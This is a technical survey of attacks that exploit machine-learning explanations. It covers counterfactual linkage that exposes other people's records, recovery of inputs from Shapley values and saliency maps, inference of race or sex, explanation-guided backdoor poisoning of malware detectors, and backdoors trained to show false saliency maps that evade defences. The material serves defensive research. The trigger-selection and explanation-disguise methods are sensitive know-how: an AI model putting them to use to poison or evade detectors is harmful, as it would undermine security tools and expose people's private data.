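| HELOC | 0.81 | 0.00 |

The figures for two synthetic generators were zero or almost zero. NICE's figure is in between because it starts from the nearest real record with the other outcome and copies that record's values into the input, one feature at a time, until the prediction changes, which sometimes means copying all of them.

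A match matters most when the counterfactual fits only one person. This was usually the case on ACS Income, but on COMPAS the average counterfactual fitted three people.

A record without a name can still identify someone. In *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) call the attack that exploits this "explanation linkage". The attacker finds the person's name from quasi-identifiers, then reads the private facts in the same record. Quasi-identifiers are facts such as age, sex and postcode that are easy to look up and together may fit only one person.

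In an invented example, a bank declines a loan to a 36-year-old woman who is a vet, divorced, and earns €38,000. Its explanation service picks the nearest approved record and tells her that she would have got the loan if she were three years older, lived in postcode 4021 and earned €8,000 more. She applies these changes to her own details and gets a description of a 39-year-old divorced vet in postcode 4021 who earns €46,000. The public register of vets lists two women in that postcode, and only one is 39. The applicant now knows this colleague's income and marital status, and that she was a customer of the bank.

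The applicant learned that her colleague was divorced even though the explanation didn't include marital status. A feature missing from the list of changes must be the same in her record and her colleague's. Shortening the list therefore doesn't hide the other person's record from someone who knows what they submitted.

An attacker could also target a specific person, such as a colleague. If the service accepts invented applicants, the attacker can enter the colleague's age, sex, postcode and profession, guess the rest, and adjust the guesses until the service declines the application. If the bank approved the colleague, her record may well be the nearest one the service can return as a counterfactual.

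This kind of matching is older than explainable AI. *A graph theoretic linkage attack on microdata in a metric space* (2014) describes the best-known case, in which Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's record in published health data by linking the data to a voter list.

*Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that postcode, sex and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of people in the United States.

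### Hiding the record in a group

Goethals and colleagues propose making the counterfactual less specific until it fits several people. A counterfactual is k-anonymous if at least k people in the training data share its quasi-identifiers. Their algorithm, CF-K, searches for similar records that also got the favourable outcome and widens the quasi-identifiers to cover them. In the invented case, the service might return "three to nine years older, living in postcodes 4020 to 4029". The private values still come from the original record.

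The wider ranges can make the advice wrong. Suppose the example classifier's service starts from the unflagged record (a, b) = (0.6, 0.7), where a is a quasi-identifier and b is private. The nearest suitable unflagged neighbour is (0.9, 0.5), so the blurred counterfactual becomes "a between 0.6 and 0.9, b equal to 0.7". But the neighbour is unflagged only because its b is lower, and when b is 0.7 the classifier flags every record with a above 0.73.

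Goethals measures this problem as pureness, the share of value combinations within the blurred counterfactual that get the promised outcome. If a is evenly spread, pureness in this example is (0.733 − 0.6)/0.3, or about 44%. In Goethals's own small loan example it is 50%, so half of the recommended combinations would still lead to a refusal.

A second measure, the normalised certainty penalty, shows how vague the advice has become. For a numerical feature, it is the width of the advised range divided by the width of the feature's full range, which is 0.3 here if a runs from 0 to 1. The overall penalty is the average across all the quasi-identifiers.

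Goethals and colleagues found that explanations get worse as k rises, and faster for minority groups, whose members are harder to hide. If a two-year age band covers five approved applicants from the majority, but it takes a 20-year band to cover five from a minority, the minority applicant gets much vaguer advice for the same privacy. They also found that blurring only the explanations preserved their quality better than blurring the whole dataset first.

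*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports that even at k = 2, far fewer counterfactuals still led to the promised outcome after blurring. Blurring usually protected sensitive attributes better, but many attacks that matched DiCE's counterfactuals against an outside dataset still succeeded.

### What a group of k does not hide

Being in a group of k people protects someone's private information only if that information differs within the group. If all five vets in a group earn between €45,000 and €47,000, the attacker learns roughly what the colleague earns without knowing which of the five she is.

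CF-K also keeps the private values exact, so an attacker can use them to link explanations that draw on the same record. Suppose the bank's data change and a later explanation uses different neighbours for the same record. One explanation gives an age of 36 to 40 and the other 39 to 44, and both give an income of €46,217. The attacker can guess that they describe the same woman and that she is 39 or 40.

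The method also depends on the provider's judgement of which facts are public. A bank may treat income as private, but the colleague's employer knows it and could use it to find her record and read her debts.

*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) proves that attackers can undo some of the blurring even when the provider treats every attribute as a quasi-identifier, provided the method blurs no more than necessary and uses a fixed hierarchy of categories. Cohen also attacked a real dataset that experts had de-identified under strict privacy rules. The proofs concern whole published datasets, so they do not directly break a single blurred counterfactual, but a service that answers thousands of requests gradually publishes something similar to such a dataset.

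### Private retrieval protects the person asking

Work on private counterfactual retrieval mostly addresses a different problem from the linkage attack. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) protects the applicant, who wants to find the nearest approved record without showing the institution their own. *What If, But Privately* (2025) continues this work and also limits what the applicant learns about the other records in the database.

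The applicant still receives one stored record. In the invented case, the bank would not learn who had asked, but the applicant could still look up her colleague in the register of vets. Hiding the requests could also make misuse harder to detect, because the bank couldn't see that someone was submitting one invented applicant after another.

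## Reconstructing the explained input

The applicant in the invented loan example learned her colleague's income because the bank returned the colleague's record. An explanation can also reveal the record it explains. Someone who finds a Shapley report in a stolen mailbox may be able to reconstruct the age, income and debts of the person it describes, even if that person's record was not in the training data.

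This kind of inversion is not on the usual list of attacks, which covers membership inference, extraction, poisoning, evasion and counterfactual leakage. Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) point out that explanations expose people whose data go into queries as well as people in the training data. There is little research on the problem. Oksuz and colleagues cover four studies, the newest from 2024.

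### Undoing a Shapley calculation

To recover a feature from a linear model's Shapley values, an attacker divides the feature's Shapley value by its weight and adds the baseline. With the Shapley values (1.5, 2.0), the weights (3, 4) and the baseline (0.5, 0.5), this gives

a = 0.5 + 1.5/3 = 1 and b = 0.5 + 2.0/4 = 1,

which is the original input, (1, 1).

The calculation works only if the model is linear with no zero weights, the Shapley values are exact, and the attacker knows the weights and the baseline. If b had a weight of 0, its Shapley value would be 0 for everybody, so the report would contain no information about b.

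An attacker who doesn't know the weights or the baseline can find both with two queries. The inputs (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.2) return Shapley values of (−1.5, −2.0) and (−0.9, −1.2). Raising a by 0.2 raises its Shapley value by 0.6, so its weight is 0.6/0.2 = 3. Its Shapley value is −1.5 at a = 0, so its baseline is 1.5/3 = 0.5. The same steps for b give a weight of 4 and a baseline of 0.5.

According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi showed in 2024 that an attacker can recover the input without error from exact Shapley values when the target is a linear regression. Toma (當麻) gives a proof, in Japanese, in *AIモデルの説明可能性 Shapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価とその対策*. The attacker fits a linear formula that predicts each feature from all the Shapley values, and the fit is exact once the attacker has more records than there are features. As in the example, every weight must be nonzero, though the proof doesn't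 say so.

The attacker also has to choose the right kind of formula. In a toy test with five records to learn from and features with a standard deviation of 1, a linear attack on a linear model made no error. A decision-tree attack given the same Shapley values was off by 1.00 on average.

If a service explains the probability instead of the score, the formula no longer holds. For the input (1, 1), the Shapley values would be about 0.29 and 0.41. The value for a would also depend on b, so the attacker would have to solve for both features at once.

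Most services also return approximate Shapley values, and any error in a Shapley value is divided by the feature's weight when the attacker recovers the feature. Because the weight of a is 3, an error of 0.3 in its Shapley value shifts the recovered feature by only 0.1. If the weight were 0.3, the same error would shift it by 1, which is the feature's full range. The features that matter most to the prediction are therefore the easiest to recover.

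### Learning the way back

When the model isn't linear, the attacker can train a second model to predict inputs from their explanations. The first attacker in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) has a set of records similar to the victim's. The attacker sends each record to the service, collects its Shapley values and trains a small neural network to predict the record from them. The attacker then uses the network to predict the victim's record from the victim's Shapley values.

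Luo and colleagues deployed their own models on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and ran IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit on their own machine. They attacked neural networks, random forests, gradient-boosted trees, and support-vector machines with smooth curved boundaries. All features ranged from 0 to 1, and with 100 queries the first attacker's estimates were off by about 0.10 on average.

An error of 0.10 is hard to interpret without comparing it with the error of a guess from population statistics. On the Adult census data, with a neural network on Google Cloud, the attack's average error was 0.077, while random draws from the population had an average error of 0.193. But random draws are a weak baseline. If 70% of people have a 1 for some feature and the rest have a 0, random draws are wrong 42% of the time, while always guessing 1 is wrong 30% of the time. The attack's lead would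 probably have been smaller against a baseline that guessed each feature's median.

Luo and colleagues' second attacker has no similar records, so it sends random inputs. To estimate a feature, it finds the random inputs with nearly the same Shapley value for that feature and averages the feature's values in those inputs. In the running example, the reported Shapley value for a is 1.5. Among random inputs from the unit square, those with a Shapley value for a within 0.15 of 1.5 have a between 0.95 and 1, so the estimate is about 0.975. If the feature's values in the matching inputs are spread over more than 0.4 of its range, the attacker leaves the feature blank.

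With 100 queries, this attacker estimated between 28% and 95% of the features, depending on the model and the data, with an average error of about 0.14. Luo and colleagues call this share the "success rate", but it counts every estimate, however inaccurate.

#### Which features and models give the most away

Luo and colleagues also measured the error for each feature. In a synthetic dataset where three of the 12 features determined the class and the rest were noise, the first attacker's error was 0.04 to 0.06 on those three features and 0.12 to 0.13 on the others.

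On a set of credit card records, the errors ranged from 0.05 to 0.28 over the first 12 features. If Luo and colleagues kept the dataset's usual column order, the attacker recovered the six repayment history features best of these and the customer's sex worst. An average error would hide this difference, which matters because a customer may care far more about one kind of information than the other.

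Random forests and boosted trees were harder to invert than neural networks and support-vector machines. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the tree models' more complicated boundaries. Another reason is that trees split features at thresholds. If a single decision tree's rule is "flag if a is above 2/3", every a above 2/3 has the same Shapley value, so the attacker learns only which side of the threshold a is on.

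Approximating the Shapley values did little to stop the attack. When Luo and colleagues reduced the error in the values from a fifth of their range to zero, on the credit card data with boosted trees, the share of features that the second attacker filled in rose only from 46.9% to 48.2%.

Dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of a neural network during training, generally made both attacks more accurate. Luo and colleagues think this is because dropout smooths the model. A provider that uses dropout to hinder membership inference may therefore make its customers' reports easier to invert.

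Luo and colleagues later found an error in the proof of a theorem that had motivated the first attack. They replaced the theorem with the observation that no two records in their experiments had the same set of Shapley values. The measured results did not depend on the theorem.

#### Disagreement about LIME

In Luo and colleagues' test, the first attack did barely better than random draws on LIME, with an average error of 0.188 against 0.193. Toma found LIME about as risky as Shapley values. Across three datasets and four kinds of model, an attacker with 100 records got 62% of the features right from LIME and 65% from Shapley values. With 1,600 records, the figures were 83% and 77%. A feature counted as right if the attacker recovered the correct category, or a number within a set distance of the true one. In a later presentation, Toma and Kikuchi (當麻 and 菊池, 2024) also describe LIME as vulnerable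 to this attack.

The way LIME handles categories may explain part of the disagreement. In the running example, LIME returns (3, 4) for everybody, which reveals nothing about the person. But in Toma's version, an altered copy gets a 1 for occupation if it has the person's occupation and a 0 otherwise. The coefficient then measures the effect of having that occupation, so an attacker who knows the effect of each occupation can work out which one the person has.

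### Rebuilding a face from a saliency map

A saliency map has the same layout as the picture it explains, so a map for a photograph of a face can show where the eyes and mouth are. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical service that reads emotions from faces, for example to check whether drivers are alert. The attacker obtains stored predictions and saliency maps, but not the photographs.

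The attacker sends other photographs to the service and trains a network to rebuild each one from its prediction and map. The best design passed the map through connections that preserve position. Designs that flattened the map into a list of numbers did worse, but still better than an attack that used only the prediction.

Among the types of map, plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network's layers, leaked the least. Grad-CAM leaked more, and gradients multiplied by the input leaked the most. In the running example, multiplying the gradient (3, 4) by the input (1, 0.6) gives (3, 2.4), so anyone who knows the gradient can divide by it to recover the input. Returning a separate Grad-CAM map for every class leaked more than returning a single map.

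Zhao and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on real photographs could identify the person in a reconstructed one. When the attack reconstructed photographs from emotion predictions, adding an explanation map made identification up to 33 times as accurate as using the prediction alone. The ratio is large partly because six emotion scores contain almost no information about who someone is. If the prediction-only attack did no better than guessing among 115 people, 33 times its accuracy would be about 29%.

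When the service had to recognise 1,000 celebrities, the gain was at most 2.4 times. The prediction gave a score for each celebrity, so the attacker had a good idea of who it was without a picture.

The service had not trained on the rebuilt photographs, so the result can't be explained by the service memorising them. But in the recognition task, the service can only recognise people it was trained on, so its training photographs and the attacker's must show the same people. The attacker may therefore have trained on other photographs of the victims, which would make their faces easier to rebuild than strangers' faces. When Zhao and colleagues trained the attack on a different collection of faces, the map still helped, but less.

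#### When the attacker makes the map

In another version, the service returns only predictions. The attacker trains a similar classifier on their own photographs and computes its Grad-CAM maps. The attacker then trains one network to guess the map from the service's prediction, and another to rebuild the photograph from the prediction and the guessed map. This attack identified people up to 2.15 times as accurately as the ordinary prediction-only attack.

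The attacker computes the guessed map from the prediction, so the map can't contain any information about the victim that wasn't in the prediction. The gain must come from better training, since the attacker's network learns from the maps which parts of a face go with which predictions. This means the ordinary prediction-only attack was not the best possible one, and some of the gain from real maps may also come from better training.

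#### Why similar pixels can mislead

A common measure of a rebuilt image's accuracy is the average squared difference between its pixels and the original's. Suppose a face fills 10% of a picture and the rest is black. If an attack gets the background right but every pixel of the face wrong by half the brightness range, the average squared difference is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy, the picture scores 0.975, though the face may be unrecognisable.

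Conversely, Zhao and colleagues note that a rebuilt face with a blurred nose and chin may still be easy to recognise by the eyes and mouth. They cropped the photographs to the face and reported identification accuracy alongside pixel similarity. Oksuz and colleagues also recommend reporting both measures, because a similarity score alone doesn't show whether the reconstruction contains the private information.

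### Inferring race or sex after removing it

An attacker may want only one hidden fact about a person. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, trained an attack model to predict race or sex from feature attributions. They tested the attack on neural networks for income, reoffending, law school grades and credit, using four attribution methods, both when the network received race and sex as inputs and when the developer had removed them from the data.

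Removing a column can leave related information in other columns. The Adult records, for instance, have a column for family relationship with values such as "Husband" and "Wife". A model that uses this column will produce different attributions for married men and women, even if it was never given their sex.

Duddu and Boutet measure success by the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of people with the attribute whom the attack identifies) and has a maximum of 1. They compare their attack with an earlier one that used only predictions. The table shows their results averaged over the four datasets and, for attributions, also over the four methods.

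| Attribute inferred | Included in the data? | From attributions | From predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Sex | Yes | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Race | No | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Sex | No | 0.77 | 0.79 |

On average, attributions leaked more than predictions when the sensitive attribute was in the data, but they gave the attacker no advantage over predictions once the developer had removed it. Duddu and Boutet nevertheless conclude that attributions leak more in both cases, and Oksuz and colleagues repeat this conclusion.

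The high scores in the lower half of the table may not reflect much leakage from either source. If a share p of people have the attribute, an attacker who answers "yes" for everybody gets an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p). On the law school data, the attack on race scored 0.93 to 0.96, with a precision of 0.92 to 0.94. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.96 if 93% of people had the attribute. On the credit data, the attack on sex scored 0.72 to 0.74, with a precision of about 0.60. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.75 if 60% had the attribute.

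Giving the attack model both predictions and attributions didn't improve the attack and sometimes made it worse. An attacker can always ignore the extra signal, so the drop must come from how the attack model learned rather than from a lack of information.

When the developer has removed race and sex from the input, the attack is mainly a threat if someone obtains the attributions without the record behind them. The service computes the attributions from the remaining features, so an attacker who already has those features learns nothing more about the person from the attributions and could try to infer race or sex from the features directly. Duddu and Boutet suggest that the network memorised private information, because no single feature was strongly correlated with race or sex. But several weakly correlated features can together reveal an attribute, and the network had not trained on the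 people in the test.

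## Poisoning guided by explanations

An explanation of the current classifier can help an attacker corrupt the training data for the next one by helping identify which records would do the most damage. The attacker still needs a way to get those records into the training set, which the explanation does not provide.

### How outsiders reach the training data

Malware detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, partly because harmless programs are so varied. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that security companies get many of these files from shared threat feeds that anyone can submit files to. A company that retrains its detector on a feed may therefore be training on an attacker's files.

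The attacker usually can't choose the labels, because the feed runs several antivirus engines on each file and uses their verdicts. A clean-label attack works within this limit by submitting harmless, correctly labelled files. Attackers who can also change labels have an easier task, according to *RAMP* (2026), but they need another way to get their data into the training set. For network intrusion detectors, *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) suggests that they could upload a poisoned dataset to a public site or bribe a company that labels data.

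Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, while targeted poisoning causes a particular mistake. Severi and colleagues call poisoning targeted only if it makes the model misclassify one chosen input, but other researchers include any attack that causes one kind of error, such as classifying intrusions as normal traffic. A backdoor affects only inputs that carry a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

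### Moving a threshold

Suppose a detector uses a single feature. The training data contain 100 benign files that average 0 on this feature and 100 malicious files that average 10. The detector's threshold is midway between the two averages, at 5. An attacker adds ten files labelled benign, each with a value of 11. The benign average rises to 110/110 = 1 and the threshold to 5.5, so a malicious file at 5.3 is now classified as benign.

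The explanation shows the attacker which feature to change. If the files had 2,000 features and the detector used only this one, extreme values on any other feature would leave the threshold at 5. Kuppa and Le-Khac got this information from counterfactuals, but most later work uses feature attributions.

A clean-label attacker would struggle to add these ten files because their value of 11 is above the malicious average, so the antivirus engines would probably label them malicious. If the engines label only files with values below 5 as benign, ten files at 4.9 raise the benign average to 0.45 and the threshold to 5.22, so the detector would still catch the file at 5.3.

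### Choosing a backdoor from Shapley values

Severi and colleagues describe the ideal backdoor by comparing a cleanly trained classifier F with the backdoored one, F_b. If x ⊕ T is the input x with the trigger T added, the attacker wants

F_b(x) = F(x) for ordinary inputs, and F_b(x ⊕ T) = benign for malware.

The trigger is a set of features with a chosen value for each. To rank the features, the attacker adds up their Shapley values over many files. Suppose feature a has Shapley values of −2, 2 and −1 in three files, and feature b has −1 in all three, where a negative value pushes the verdict towards "benign". The absolute values total 5 for a and 3 for b, so a has more influence on the model. The signed values total −1 for a and −3 for b, so b points more consistently to "benign".

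Severi and colleagues then choose values in one of two ways. One is to pick each value separately, preferring values that are rare or have little influence on the current model, so that few existing files work against the new pattern. The other is to look for a combination that already occurs in harmless files, which makes the poisoned files harder to spot.

They tested the attack on 600,000 Windows files with 2,351 features each, and on smaller sets of PDF files and Android apps. The last column covers only malware that the clean model had detected.

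| Detector | Attacker | Poisoned share of training data | Malware with the trigger still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, Windows | Full access, changes any 8 features | 0.25% | 31% |
| Boosted trees, Windows | Full access, changes any 8 features | 1% | 3% |
| Neural network, Windows | Full access, changes any 32 features | 1% | 5% |
| Boosted trees, Windows | Queries only, limited to 17 features | 1% | 45% |
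| Random forest, PDF | Limited to 30 features | 1.5% | 21% |
| Linear model, Android | Uses a surrogate, limited to 30 features | 2% | 43% |

Accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed. More poison didn't always help the attacker. With one 16-feature trigger, raising the poisoned share from 0.5% to 2% increased the neural network's detection rate from 21% to 54%.

The limit of 17 features reflects what Severi and colleagues' editing tool could change in real Windows files. They used it to try to add the trigger for the boosted trees to 100 harmless and 100 malicious files. The tool altered 75 of the harmless files, all of which stayed harmless. Only 47 of the malicious files still behaved maliciously. If 45% of working malware is still detected, about 0.47 × 0.55 = 26% of the original malware would both work and evade detection, assuming the two rates are independent. An attacker who writes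 new malware could design it to suit the trigger.

The attacks don't require a service that returns explanations, because the attacker can compute Shapley values by querying the model or using a surrogate. When the attacker used a surrogate and the 17 editable features, the boosted trees still detected 55% of the malware and the neural network detected 57%. A weaker attacker, who also had only a fifth of the training data and used the less conspicuous strategy, lowered the boosted trees' detection rate by about 11 percentage points with 1% poison and 40 with 4%.

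Every attack used Shapley values to choose the trigger's features, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed. Their effect on the choice of feature values is easier to judge, because an attacker can find rare values without an explanation. With 1% poison, the boosted trees detected 15% of the malware when the trigger used rare values and 3% when it used values chosen with attributions. Rare values worked slightly better for the attacker on the neural network with a 16-feature trigger, where it detected 34% of the malware instead of 37%.

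### Filtering out the poison

Severi and colleagues also tested three ways to remove poisoned files before training. All three used only the 32 most important features, and the attacker was limited to the 17 editable ones.

An isolation forest, which flags records that are easy to separate from the rest, found all 6,000 poisoned files when the attacker had chosen each trigger value separately. It also discarded 11,000 to 15,000 harmless files. After retraining, the detectors caught over 99% of malware with the trigger. The isolation forest found at most 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files when the triggers imitated existing harmless files. But those triggers were weak, since the detectors caught 83% to 85% of the malware carrying them even without filtering.

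Spectral signatures, which removes the 15% of benign-labelled files with the highest outlier scores, discarded about 45,000 harmless files and at most 962 poisoned ones. Discarding 15% at random would have removed about 900 poisoned files. The third method, clustering, removed up to 64% of the poisoned files but also discarded roughly a third or more of the harmless ones.

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, repeated the attack on newer Windows files from a 2024 dataset. With 1% poison and randomly chosen harmless files, the three strategies they took from Severi and colleagues got only 7% to 16% of the malware past boosted-tree classifiers. When the attacker instead poisoned harmless files that resembled malware, the same strategies succeeded 72% to 99% of the time.

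The threshold example suggests why. Adding a marker to ten benign files at 0 does little to make the model learn the marker, because it already classifies those files correctly. If the ten benign files are at 6, the model wrongly flags them. Learning the rule "marker means benign" corrects all ten mistakes, but it can also let malware with the marker pass.

Utomo and colleagues also found triggers that were both strong and hard to filter. One of their own strategies got 99% of the malware past the classifier on the 2024 data, while the isolation forest found only 10% of the poisoned files. They changed feature values directly instead of building working programs, so real attacks would probably succeed less often.

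### Power signals and substations

*On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026) applies the method to radio signals, using Shapley values to choose which part of a signal should carry a trigger.

Sánchez Collado adds a comparison with randomly chosen features, which Severi and colleagues' study lacks. One target was a neural network that sorts power signals into normal ones and 16 kinds of disturbance. The attacker added noise to selected features of the training data, and the retrained model was tested on clean signals.

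| Features altered | Number of features | Accuracy | Disturbances classified as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98% | 26 |
| Random choice | 160 | 69% | 1,063 |
| Top features by SHAP | 160 | 80% | 1,056 |
| Top features by layer-wise relevance propagation | 160 | 48% | 189 |
| Top features by LIME | 160 | 39% | 141 |
| Features on both the SHAP and relevance propagation lists | 43 | 97% | 276 |

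LIME was much more useful than random choice for indiscriminate poisoning, but SHAP was no better than random choice for making the model miss disturbances. Sánchez Collado highlights the last row, where the model missed ten times as many disturbances as before but lost only about one point of accuracy. But the standard deviation of the 276 errors was 372, and no test used 43 random features. Altering fewer features may be enough to preserve accuracy, however the attacker chooses them.

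The counts also varied widely under random poisoning. In one example, the model classified all 1,425 signals of one disturbance type as normal. An average can therefore depend heavily on how often the model misses a whole type.

The other targets were random forests that detect intrusions in two kinds of substation traffic. For Sampled Values, a protocol that carries electrical measurements, the clean detector classified 81 attacks as normal traffic. Poisoning eight random features raised this to 97, and poisoning the eight features ranked highest by SHAP raised it to 194. Accuracy stayed at about 99%. The detector for the other protocol, MMS, never classified an attack as normal traffic, whichever features the attacker chose.

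Another part of the same experiment casts doubt on the Sampled Values result as evidence for the value of explanations. Sánchez Collado also combined the SHAP list with one based on permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled. Both lists contained the same eight features, so poisoning the shared features should have had the same effect as poisoning the combined list, but the first produced 182 mistakes and the second produced 80. Something other than the choice of features must have affected the counts.

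Two other attacks were limited to what an attacker could do to real equipment. In one, simulated false satellite time signals shifted the timestamps, which the explanations ranked most important in the Sampled Values data. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 93.3% at worst, but the attack changed 68,303 of 84,000 records. In the other, the attacker trained a surrogate of the S7 intrusion detector, explained it, and replayed harmless packets while the developer was collecting data. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.4% when the replays increased the chosen feature by 1%, and to 68.4% at 5%. Neither attack was compared with one that didn't use explanations.

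### Randomising the attributions

Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *XRand*, propose a defence that hides which features matter most. It uses local differential privacy, which randomises an answer before the recipient sees it. For a randomising method A, any two explanations w and w′, and any output z, the guarantee is

Pr[A(w) = z] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(w′) = z].

As before, a smaller ε gives stronger protection. XRand applies the guarantee to the top of the feature ranking:

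1. The provider adds up the Shapley values over its own training data and ranks the features by how strongly they point to "benign".
2. For each of the top k features, XRand randomly decides whether to keep it in place or swap it with one of the next τ features. It favours swaps that make the explanation less inaccurate.
3. XRand adjusts each caller's explanation as little as possible to match the new ranking.

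The random swaps happen only once, so an attacker can't remove them by averaging repeated answers, as they might with the noise in Kuppa and Le-Khac's defence.

With k = 10 and τ = 50, a total ε of 1 allows 0.1 for each feature. If all 50 replacements are equally likely, each top feature has about a 2% chance of keeping its place. Raising ε to 10 increases this to about 5%.

Nguyen, Lai and colleagues ran Severi and colleagues' attack using the randomised explanations. With a 1% poisoning rate and ε = 1, the attack's success rate against boosted trees fell from 77.8% to 10.2%. At ε = 10, the rate was 5.3% against a neural network, 9.6% for PDF files and 7% for Android apps.

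The XRand paper also reports that the explanations stayed faithful to the model. The test erased the top 20% of features in each explanation, about 470 of the 2,351, and measured the change in the prediction. But XRand moves features only within the first 60 places of the overall ranking, so the test would erase mostly the same features with or without XRand. An analyst who reads only the top ten could see a very different list. Because the swaps target features that point to "benign", explanations for passing a file are likely to be distorted more than explanations for flagging one.

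The experiments set k equal to the number of features in the attacker's trigger, which a real provider wouldn't know. They also assumed the attacker relied on the explanations the service returned. XRand doesn't alter the Shapley values an attacker computes from a surrogate, and Severi and colleagues' attack also worked with those values.

### Backdoors that also falsify the explanation

Explanations can help defenders find a backdoor. When an ordinary backdoored image classifier sees the trigger, its saliency map tends to highlight it. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, train the model to hide this evidence. For each training input x, they minimise

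(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × d(h(x), r_x),

where h(x) is the model's explanation, r_x is the explanation the attacker wants, d measures the difference between them, and λ sets how much the explanation counts. For ordinary inputs, r_x is the original model's explanation, so nothing seems to have changed. For inputs with the trigger, the attacker also replaces the correct label with the desired one and chooses between two kinds of false explanation:

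- A red herring points to something irrelevant or harmless.
- A full disguise shows what the original model would have highlighted if the trigger were absent.

A full disguise suits images. If the trigger makes the model call a dog a car, the explanation map still highlights the dog's head and not the trigger. A full disguise makes little sense for malware, because an analyst would see a file marked harmless alongside evidence that it is malicious. Noppel and colleagues therefore used a red herring against an Android malware classifier. The classifier marked malware containing the trigger as harmless and highlighted harmless features.

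On CIFAR-10, the fully disguised backdoor changed the prediction for at least 99.8% of images with the trigger, and accuracy on clean images stayed within about one percentage point of the original 91.9%. It also defeated two defences that rely on saliency maps. SentiNet cuts out the highlighted region and tests whether it changes the predictions for other images. The highlighted region overlapped an ordinary trigger by 71%, but a disguised one by less than 1%. Februus removes the highlighted region and fills the gap with generated content. This reduced an ordinary backdoor's success from 100% to 6.3%, but the disguised backdoor still worked on over 99% of images.

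Noppel and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the training process, which is much more access than someone submitting files to a threat feed has. This assumption is realistic when a customer outsources training or uses a model from an untrusted source. Severi and colleagues doubt that it applies to security companies, which usually keep control of the training software.

A backdoor can also let people who know its trigger recover a manipulated network's original explanations. Baniecki and Biecek describe earlier work by Viering and colleagues, who altered a network to give false Grad-CAM maps unless the trigger is present. Anyone who doesn't know the trigger is misled.

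Adding noise to the input didn't stop Noppel and colleagues' backdoors, because the noise harmed ordinary predictions before it disabled the trigger. Averaging explanations over noisy copies of the input helped slightly, until the attacker trained the model to account for the averaging. Using a different explanation method was more promising, because a backdoor that manipulated one method's explanations often failed to manipulate another's. Noppel and colleagues successfully trained a model against three methods at once, but the disguise was less accurate for one of them than when they targeted it alone. The analyst's best chance of seeing the trigger is therefore to use a method that the attacker didn't anticipate.

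## Evasion guided by explanations

An explanation can show an attacker how to change an input to evade a classifier. The attacker only has to change the input and doesn't need a way to alter the training data, as poisoning requires.

### One search with two purposes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to get a wrong prediction. Finding one is almost the same problem as finding a counterfactual, since both mean searching for the smallest allowed change that alters the prediction. In the running example, both searches start at (1, 1) and end at (0.76, 0.68) if every change is allowed.

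*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) defines an adversarial example as one that changes the model's prediction but not the input's true class. Malware changed to pass a classifier is still malware, so the new prediction is wrong. By contrast, an applicant who follows a counterfactual's advice and really earns more has become a better risk, so the new prediction is probably right.

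The allowed changes also differ, since a recourse tool excludes changes a person can't make, while an evader excludes changes that would stop the attack from working.

### What the attacker can really change

If the malware only works when b stays at 1, then a has to fall to one third, and the smallest change grows from 0.4 to 0.67. If the program also breaks once a is below 0.5, the best the attacker can reach is (0.5, 1), which scores 1.5 + 4 − 5 = 0.5, so the classifier still flags it. An experiment that only edits the numbers would count this file as a successful evasion.

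Features can also depend on each other. Suppose the attacker lowers feature a by adding harmless content to the file, and every drop of 0.1 in a raises b by 0.05. Each such step lowers the score by only 0.1, because the rise in b adds back 0.2 of the 0.3 removed by lowering a. Even with a at 0, b would be 1.5 and the score would be 1, so this attack never succeeds.

An attacker who knows the right feature values must still build an object that has them. For a model that predicts a driver's route, Sánchez Collado found counterfactuals in which changing a distance by 0.4 to 1.2 km changed the prediction. An attacker can't change the length of a road, so they would have to falsify the map or the sensor data. For network traffic, Sánchez Collado says that the altered packets in a realistic attack must keep their structure, follow the protocol, look plausible and survive the detector's preprocessing.

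### Malware

In *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020) used attributions to decide which features of a Windows program to change. Their attacker trains a surrogate model and uses it to compute attributions for a malicious file. The attacker then picks the important features that should be safe to change and tries preset values for them, one feature at a time, until the target, a boosted-tree classifier with 2,381 features, classifies the file as harmless.

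The table compares this with an attacker who ranks the features at random. Four attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, gave nearly the same results.

| What the surrogate shares with the target | Evasion with attributions | Evasion with a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and features | 38% | 36% |
| Features only | 34% to 35% | 12% |
| Some of the features | 34% | 0.1% |

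In the top row, attributions add less than two points, so the list of safe changes must account for nearly all of the attack's success. The gains in the other rows are much larger but hard to interpret. A random ranking doesn't use the surrogate, so it is unclear why different training data should cut the ranking's success by two thirds. In the bottom row, a random attacker would waste some changes on features that the target ignores. But the target used about 64% of the surrogate's features, so wasted changes can't easily explain a fall from 12% to 0.1%.

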